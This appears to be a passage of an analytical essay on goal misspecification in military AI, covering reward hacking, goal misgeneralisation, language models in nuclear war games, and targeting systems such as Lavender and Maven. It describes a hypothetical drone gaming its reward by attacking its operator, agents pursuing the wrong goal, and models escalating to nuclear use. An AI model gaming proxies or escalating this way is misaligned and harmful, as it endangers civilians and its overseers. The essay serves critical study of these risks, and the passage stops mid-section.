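The drone story is partly sound as an argument about reward design. If a system earns points only for destroyed sites, it misses out on points each time the operator refuses a strike, and anything that stops the refusals raises its score. Penalizing one way of stopping them leaves the others open. But the story works only if the drone can fire without permission. If the weapon stays locked until the operator sends a release code, a drone that kills the operator can't earn any more points. The simulator would also have to include the operator and the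 tower as possible targets, and the drone would have to attack one of them during training, by chance or by planning, before it could learn that doing so raised its score.

### A coin at the end of the level

Checking the reward does not reveal goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward exactly matches what the researchers wanted.

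1. They trained an agent on a large variety of levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.
2. The agent became good at reaching the coin.
3. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach.
4. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

Going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, but moving right seems to have been easier to learn.

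An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, which could make the failure look milder than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, while an untrained baseline program that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than pursuing the coin.

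In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But to vary the training this way, an engineer has to think of the coin's position as something that might change. A targeting model has thousands of such features, including the season, the paint on the vehicles and the side of the river the enemy happened to be on.

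Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or tested for and those it meets in use, and it is common in war. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that testing only in temperate Europe can worsen the problem, because engineers who keep adjusting a model to do well in those tests may make it perform worse in places it was originally trained for.

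The desert model may just be incompetent at telling one vehicle from another. By contrast, a drone that had learned to identify enemy trucks as the vehicles that leave a tree line would still find, track and hit its targets well, but some of them would be tractors. Its wrong goal would be harder to notice than incompetence, which tends to show up quickly as crashes and missed shots, because the drone would still record direct hits. However, the experimental evidence comes from small games, and a military system with better training data might avoid the problem.

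### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

The boat's score left out finishing the race, and the imaginary drone's score left out the operator's life. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled mathematically what happens to the things an objective omits. In their model, people value several things and always prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing at once. People give a machine an objective that includes only some of those things, and the machine pursues it as far as the resources allow.

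If optimization converges, everything omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If any omitted thing were still above that level, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something the objective includes, and score higher, so optimization would not yet have converged.

Suppose an intelligence cell has 10 analyst-hours a day to divide between clearing targets (a hours) and rechecking old records (b hours). The true value of the day's work is √a + √b, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The commander's software counts only the hours spent clearing targets.

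| Hours clearing targets (a) | Hours rechecking records (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split between clearing and rechecking is best. If the cell starts at two hours of clearing, the software's first changes improve the results, and a commander who watches both the count and the results will come to trust it. Past the even split, the count doubles from 5 to 10 while the true value falls by 29%. Most of that loss comes when the software cuts the last hour of rechecking.

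The loss in this example is limited because nobody can spend less than zero hours on rechecking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the true value eventually falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or not worth the resources it takes, and at least one omitted thing must be able to get bad enough. Neglecting paperwork can do only fairly limited harm, but much more harm is possible if the goal omits the safety of the people living near the targets.

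The theorem assumes that the machine optimises all the way, that nobody changes the objective, and that resources are fully in use, so it does not show that every incomplete goal does harm. An office that wastes three hours a day, for example, could use them both to clear more targets and to recheck more records. The table also shows that a moderate push can help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people can gain from an incomplete objective if they revise it often enough or can stop the machine from affecting what the objective omits. Either remedy requires someone to monitor what has been left out.

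### Why military aims are hard to specify

Military aims may be impossible to specify completely, because much of what commanders want depends on the situation, and they disagree about some of the rest.

Armies have long known that orders cannot cover every situation. An American commander issues a statement of intent along with the plan, giving the purpose of the operation and the situation it should bring about. Subordinates can then act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. This works because they already share much of the commander's understanding. For example, a lieutenant ordered to stop supplies on a road would know, without a written exception, to let the village's drinking water through.

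One experiment suggests how stating intent to a language model can go wrong. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had three OpenAI models simulate teams of American advisers in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to an aircraft carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Compared with runs that omitted these priorities, including them made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose "Fire at Chinese Vessels" and to let an AI weapon operate fully automatically. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon.

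Firing first protects sailors if China's response is ignored. The president's order of priorities can arguably be read that way, although a human adviser would probably understand that a war with China would be bad for American sailors. All the human teams in the study received the priorities, so the study did not measure how those sentences changed their choices. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model now.

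The laws of war raise a further problem because their central terms describe judgements rather than things a sensor can detect. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who carries shells to a gun crew may lose that protection and regain it by the next morning. On a drone's camera feed, a crate of shells looks much like a crate of onions. The Red Cross published detailed guidance in 2009 on what counts as direct participation, but governments and lawyers still dispute parts of it. Engineers who train a classifier to recognise fighters need examples labelled "fighter", and each label is an analyst's opinion about whether someone was taking a direct part in hostilities.

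Proportionality is even harder. The protocol forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage tonight, if an enemy brigade has to cross it, and almost none tomorrow. An image of the bridge doesn't show this. Even people who have all the facts disagree about what is excessive. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and a veteran commander would weigh military advantage against civilian harm in the same way. If an army trained a model on their judgments, its choice of labellers would determine what the model treats as excessive, a question the law leaves open.

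Lamparth and colleagues note that turning ethical rules of engagement into something a model can train on is still an open research problem. They argue that fine-tuning a model on classified military data would not solve it, because fine-tuning makes some choices more likely without guaranteeing any of them.

### DARPA's attempts to measure judgement

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, focuses on battlefield triage, where medics with too little time have to choose whom to treat. Its researchers try to measure how particular experts decide and to build software that decides similarly, rather than to find the correct choice.

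Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) reported some of the programme's results in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They wrote 62 triage scenarios that test six attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who seem to deserve it more. They then instructed language models to decide as someone high or low in one of these attributes would, and found they could shift the models' choices in the intended direction. How well this worked depended on the model and the attribute.

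This is progress on a narrow version of the problem. It replaces the question of what is right with the question of whom to imitate, which someone still has to answer. Triage also avoids the worst part of targeting, since a medic does not have to decide how many bystander deaths are acceptable in order to kill an enemy commander.

Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, only covers measurement. In late 2024 DARPA chose seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. A commander could use good benchmarks to decide to keep a weapon out of a crowded town. But they would not make the weapon any better at judging proportionality, and if contractors started training their systems to pass the benchmarks, the scores would become another proxy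 for the intended goal.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have also given language models goals in prose and tested what they do when the stakes are extremely high. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes war games in which eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

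Every model escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly and without an obvious trigger. Of the four models that companies had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions, while such actions made up about 0.2% of those taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, took nuclear actions about 7% of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." This later training therefore seems to matter a lot, though Rivera and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept.

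Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts, who played the same Taiwan game in 48 teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But the models' simulated discussions were far too harmonious, and describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no difference.

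*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 games, with 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, and in 76% at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

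Payne's 95% figure may overstate the share of games in which a player used a nuclear weapon. The count includes every action at or above the rung for tactical use, and the threat of a strategic attack sits higher on the ladder even though it involves no launch. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a feature of the game that imitates accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less drastic both times.

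GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that training for harmlessness had given it a strong reluctance to escalate, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. Small phrases in the briefing mattered too. Claude once justified a nuclear threat by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'", which reads like background rather than an order.

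*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found less alarming results. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8% of answers, for Baidu's ERNIE, and 23%, for Zhipu's GLM. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap in results.

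Part of the gap between the two results arises because Jensen and colleagues report a rate per answer and Payne reports a rate per game. A game in Payne's study had about 16 turns and two players, so roughly 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, 47% of games would include at least one nuclear choice. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since a benchmark question has no opponent who escalates in return and no defeat to avoid.

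Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once will see one confident recommendation, with no sign that another run might contradict it. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That may be reasonable, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. Differences between languages are harder to justify, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

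All these experiments used simulated crises, and models may behave differently in a real one. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, with fictional states and rules for who wins. A model that launches a nuclear strike to avoid losing such a game may be faithfully pursuing a goal that the game's designer set without accounting for deaths. Jensen and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions do not resemble real use, and they have no human answers for comparison. When they let models reject all the options in a sample of escalation prompts, the models did so 19% of the time. Real decision-support software would also have its own instructions, documents and restrictions, and companies have since released newer models than those tested.

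The objection is a good reason not to treat 95% or 2% as a forecast. But it isn't reassuring, because the models might as easily behave worse in a real crisis as better. Their choices varied with the deadline, the country, the language and chance, so restraint in one test is weak evidence of restraint under different conditions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model in military use will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

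## Target lists produced at machine speed

The targeting software that armies have used in Gaza and Iran does a narrower job than the models in these war games. It produces lists of people and buildings to attack, and officers approve or reject the entries. Such a decision-support system typically starts with data the army already has, such as phone records, drone video and files on known fighters. It scores each candidate by its resemblance to past targets, sorts the candidates by score, and sends officers those above a threshold.

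A longer list is usually a less accurate one, because the software's surest cases are at the top. Suppose a system has scored everyone in a city, with these results:

| Score | People with this score | Fighters among them | Civilians on the list if it stops here | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 to 89 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,500 | 12.5% |
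| 70 to 79 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 25% |

With the threshold at 70, a quarter of the people on the list are civilians. But lowering it from 80 to 70 added 10,000 people, half of them civilians. An officer deciding whether to lower the threshold needs the second figure, which a report on the list's average accuracy doesn't include.

As with Patriot, the threshold ought to depend on how bad each kind of error is, but a daily quota makes it depend on how many names are required. If a unit has to deliver 100 names a day, and each day's strikes remove the names with the highest scores, the unit has to lower the threshold until 100 of the remaining names score above it, even if nobody has decided that killing a civilian now matters less.

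Targets per day is a tempting proxy because running out of targets is a real problem for a commander. But the count also rises when analysts skip checks. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to compare one target with recent imagery. Checking 50 targets in an eight-hour day would then take 25 analysts, and checking 1,000 would take 500. If the software speeds up only the listing, the commander must find 475 more analysts, strike fewer targets or check less, and checking less is the easiest way to keep the count high.

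Armies have chosen bad measures without software. In Vietnam the United States wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and there was no moving front line to show progress, so commanders counted bodies. Officers' careers came to depend on the count. In Operation Speedy Express, in 1968 and 1969, one American division reported about 10,900 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, which suggests that many of the reported dead were civilians or were made up. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% of those who answered said units often inflated the count.

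### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two systems in Gaza that produce targets on a large scale, the Gospel, which marks buildings, and Lavender, which marks people. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from two joint investigations by the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based largely on anonymous interviews with current and former intelligence personnel.

The Gospel removed a limit on how long Israel could keep bombing. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, as saying that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. In 2021, Kochavi said, "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". Intelligence sources said that the air force had previously run out of targets with military value, after ten days of fighting in 2021 and after three weeks in 2014. In 2023 it had not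 run out after nearly two months, despite a much higher rate of attack:

| Israeli campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

A source who had worked in the army's target-production unit told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This is the most direct evidence that the number of targets had become a measure of success. It is one person's impression, but Kochavi's pride in the same number makes it more believable.

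Software does not explain the whole increase. Israel was also fighting a much bigger war, after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October killed around 1,200 people. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", which include residential towers and public buildings. Sources who had planned such strikes said their purpose was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the army said that it attacks only military targets. If the sources are right, software that suggested a tower block was serving its users' actual goal, and the strike would be a legal matter rather than a case of goal misspecification.

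According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the Lavender system learned from files on known members of Hamas and of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched for the same features in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists suspicious features such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

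About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged 90% of the selections correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system had flagged some 37,000 people.

Before a strike on a suspected junior militant, the officer had to confirm only that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer identified as B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and told +972 Magazine, "I had zero added value as a human". The check could catch a mistake only when the target was a woman, but B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed a phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

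Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a flagged person entered the family home, and the army usually bombed the house at that point. For junior militants, it used unguided bombs to save expensive ones. One source said that in the first weeks of the war officers could kill up to 15 civilians for each junior militant, and another said 20. B. recalled that the limit later fell to five and then rose again. On several occasions, the army approved a strike on a senior commander that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

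The goal could have been misspecified in two places, the training labels and the threshold for choosing targets. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on such examples will flag people who communicate like civil servants. B. said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. At times the system then began listing police officers and civil defence staff.

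Applied to 37,000 people, the reported 10% error rate gives 3,700 wrongly flagged. But staff had measured that rate on one sample, and the number of people flagged changed constantly with the threshold. A 10% error rate would also mean that 33,300 people were correctly flagged, more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel estimated Hamas had. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but then Lavender would have flagged almost every fighter in Gaza. It seems more likely that the definition of a militant had widened, or that the error rate at the peak was above 10%.

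Better identification would also have prevented only a small part of the harm that the rules permitted. Take ten strikes on people whom Lavender flagged, one of them flagged by mistake, and let each strike kill 15 bystanders, the lower of the two reported limits. The nine strikes on real militants kill 135 civilians, and the mistaken one kills 16, counting the target. Perfect software would have saved those 16. The other 135 would have died because people decided that a junior militant was worth 15 civilian lives and that a family home was the easiest place to strike. (These are maximums, since nobody has published the average number killed per strike.)

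### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The military says it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

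Part of this statement is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave in 2023, before the war. In a recording obtained by +972 Magazine, the lecturer describes software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, says that the army used it in May 2021, and stresses that people make the final decisions. The rest of the statement may accurately describe the rules without contradicting the officers, who were describing what they did.

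The officers' accounts are not fully consistent either. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war. Others said that the army approved Lavender's lists after about two weeks and added most of the names after that. If all these accounts are right, the army stopped bombing junior militants at about the time it started relying on Lavender to find them.

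*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

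### The school in Minab

The United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target. The school building had once been part of the naval compound. Satellite images show a wall between the two by October 2016 and a football pitch beside the school by August 2017, but the American military's records still classified the building as a naval facility.

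The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note, but nobody updated the record. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

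The military's own intelligence systems also warned users that the information about the site was out of date, but the users went ahead anyway, CNN reported in July 2026.

President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left planners only days to compile targets, officials told Bloomberg. The Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. American doctrine has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it used this step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

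The Pentagon had few staff left working on civilian harm. NPR (2026) reported that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon office for learning from civilian deaths by about 90%. An American official told NPR that CENTCOM had only one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, who advised that office on precision warfare until he lost his job in the cuts, said in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody had verified whether the site was still a military target or whether civilians were inside.

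Teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children after hearing that Tehran was under attack. Many parents had not arrived when the first Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school at about 11:22 a.m. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, found that nine strikes hit the area within a minute and a half and that the school was the fourth building struck. Investigators found that two missiles hit the school, though accounts differ on how far apart. Iranian media were reporting a strike on a girls' school by 1:47 p.m., and Forensic Architecture argues that American forces had a chance to reassess before they struck again.

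Iran's final official toll is 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. American reports have mostly used higher figures from the weeks after the strike. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165 civilians, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175. On any of these counts, the strike was the deadliest reported in the war, as Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) noted for the Associated Press in July.

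### Software, records or people

Many people immediately blamed AI for the deadly school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called that speculation wrong. Its sources, former military officials and others familiar with the operation, blamed people who had overlooked clear signs of a school, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

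*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called each of them tragic. The comparison is a strong argument against treating Minab as a new kind of accident, because American forces were attacking the wrong people and buildings long before Maven could suggest 1,000 targets in a day.

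Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave a different emphasis in September, telling Bloomberg that the strike resulted from a "cascade of preventable failures". The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV used the phrase in the headline of *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). The officials listed gaps in the information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. They spoke six months after Semafor's sources and were closer to the evidence, but both groups were anonymous. Because overreliance on AI is a human error, the two accounts also disagree less than the headlines suggest.

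The inquiry's report could settle some of this. Members of Congress demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published it by mid-October. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relays a Bloomberg story that the report had been almost finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that American forces had aimed at the school building itself, knowing there was a substantial risk that it was civilian.

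If the record had been correct, the building would almost certainly not have been on the list. The first fault was therefore a data error under the test for separating wrong goals from other causes, and nothing published shows that Maven or Claude misread anything. But the record had been wrong for years without causing any deaths. The strike happened only because a process also accepted the record, and two parts of the goal may have been misspecified in that process.

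One possible factor is the pressure for speed. If planners were judged on having enough targets ready for an overwhelming assault within days, old database entries helped them, and time spent checking those entries counted against them. However, no official has described a quota, and a president's deadline can make people careless even without one.

A targeting system could also check the age of its data and hold back any building without an image from, say, the past 90 days. The software described by CNN evidently detected that the information was old, but it only displayed a warning, and users could continue. It isn't publicly known whether Maven's ranking accounted for the age of the evidence, or whether its users ever saw the warnings.

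Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures even when it didn't create the faulty intelligence. That is plausible for Minab. An analyst with 1,000 targets and a deadline would have had less time than one with 50 targets to look up the building and perhaps find the school's website. But the earlier strikes in Afghanistan are a reason not to be too confident that a slower process would have saved the school.

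### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether targeting software raises or lowers civilian deaths overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tried to find out by looking at Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. The study, a collaboration between *The Intercept* and the casualty monitor Airwars, used Airwars' records of strikes attributed to American forces. It compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures:

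| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before Maven, the average strike killed 0.39 civilians. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise of about a third in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

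Maven was also only one of several changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The declaration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military began to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

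The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, which makes it hard to compare them with strikes that did not. In February 2024, however, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets in a series of air strikes in Iraq. Airwars identified a civilian killed in those strikes as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

Shabibi acknowledges that the data cannot establish AI's role and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they are also compatible with Maven being a useful tool introduced just as the rules got worse. Still, one would expect more strikes from software designed partly to find more targets faster, and even if the civilian toll per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed more civilians than 64.

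### How well Maven recognises objects

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In that data, as cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The first models were worse, with detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain below 30% and at times below 10%, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites. The figures for the first models may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

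Image recognition has improved much since these measurements, so they may well understate what Maven can do now. They also combine errors with very different consequences. Missing a tank and labeling a tractor as a tank both lower a model's accuracy, but only the second puts a farmer on a target list.

A strike can be wrong even when the detection behind it is accurate. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and how the ground commander then called in an attack on it. According to a survivor named Barakat, the people inside were three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them and blew off Barakat's right arm. The American military rejected Barakat's claim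 and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it.

### How the same tools could protect civilians

The Barisha detection also shows why many officers want this software, since it found something that people had overlooked. If an analyst misses 16 objects in 100, and a model recognises 60% of objects and makes its mistakes independently of the analyst, the two together would miss about six. Some of the extra objects the model catches might be ambulances or children on a roof. Manson says in an interview reposted by Techyes that many of Maven's military operators wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, told *The Intercept* and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, though it has an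 obvious interest in saying so.

Using software may also reduce the influence of grief and anger on targeting. B., the senior Israeli officer, criticised the pressure for more targets but trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a fair point about revenge, which +972 Magazine's other sources described plenty of. It is a weaker defence of Lavender, because the same vengeful mood influenced how many civilian deaths the army would accept for each name on the list.

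The most practical proposal is to use software's speed to check targets. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The Minab school had a website and social media accounts, so even a crude comparison might have caught it. Software could run the same comparison on 1,000 targets far faster than analysts could. But users had already ignored warnings that the information about the building was old. Another warning would help only if someone had to resolve it before the target could go forward.

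## How one error becomes many

The share of wrong targets on a list does not determine how many wrong strikes an army will carry out. That also depends on how fast the army works and how soon somebody stops it:

expected wrong actions = actions per day × share that are wrong × correction delay in days

The correction delay is the time from the first wrong action until the system stops repeating it. During that time, people have to notice the error and decide to stop the system, and the stop has to take effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides control in general into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each can fail by itself. An indicator may lag behind events, the people in charge may freeze, or they may act at the wrong moment.

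Two hypothetical armies use the same faulty rule, which makes 5% of their targets wrong. The first army's analysts pick 50 targets a day by hand, while the second army's software picks 1,000, about as many as Maven reportedly suggested on the first day of the Iran war. Both armies need two days to notice the fault, one day to decide to stop and another to withdraw the orders already sent.

| | By hand | By software |
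|---|---|---|
| Targets per day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong targets per day | 2.5 | 50 |
| Wrong targets before anyone notices (2 days) | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong targets while officers decide (1 day) | 2.5 | 50 |
| Wrong targets while the stop takes effect (1 day) | 2.5 | 50 |
| Total | 10 | 200 |

To keep its total down to ten, the second army would have to notice the problem, decide to stop and do so in less than five hours. Otherwise, its software would need an error rate of 0.25%, a twentieth of the analysts' rate.

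Speed can also help people notice an error. If one wrong strike in 20 leads to a complaint that reaches someone who can act on it, both armies will carry out 20 wrong strikes, on average, by the time of the first such complaint. That takes the analysts eight days and the software less than ten hours, so the faster system does no more damage up to that point. But an office then has to process the complaint, and each day of delay adds 50 wrong strikes with the software, compared with 2.5 with the analysts. At Minab, the school's record reportedly stayed wrong for years after an analyst had flagged the changes.

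The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes a steady pace and a steady share of errors, and it counts a strike on an empty shed the same as a strike on a crowded school. It also covers only errors that stop once somebody finds and corrects a fault. If a system is wrong 5% of the time for many unrelated reasons, correcting one fault will leave the other errors in place.

### A hundred operators and one model

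The formula gives an average, and very different patterns of error can produce the same average. If 100 operators each judge one target and are each wrong 1% of the time, the expected number of errors is one. If their mistakes are also independent, the chance of ten or more errors is about one in 13 million.

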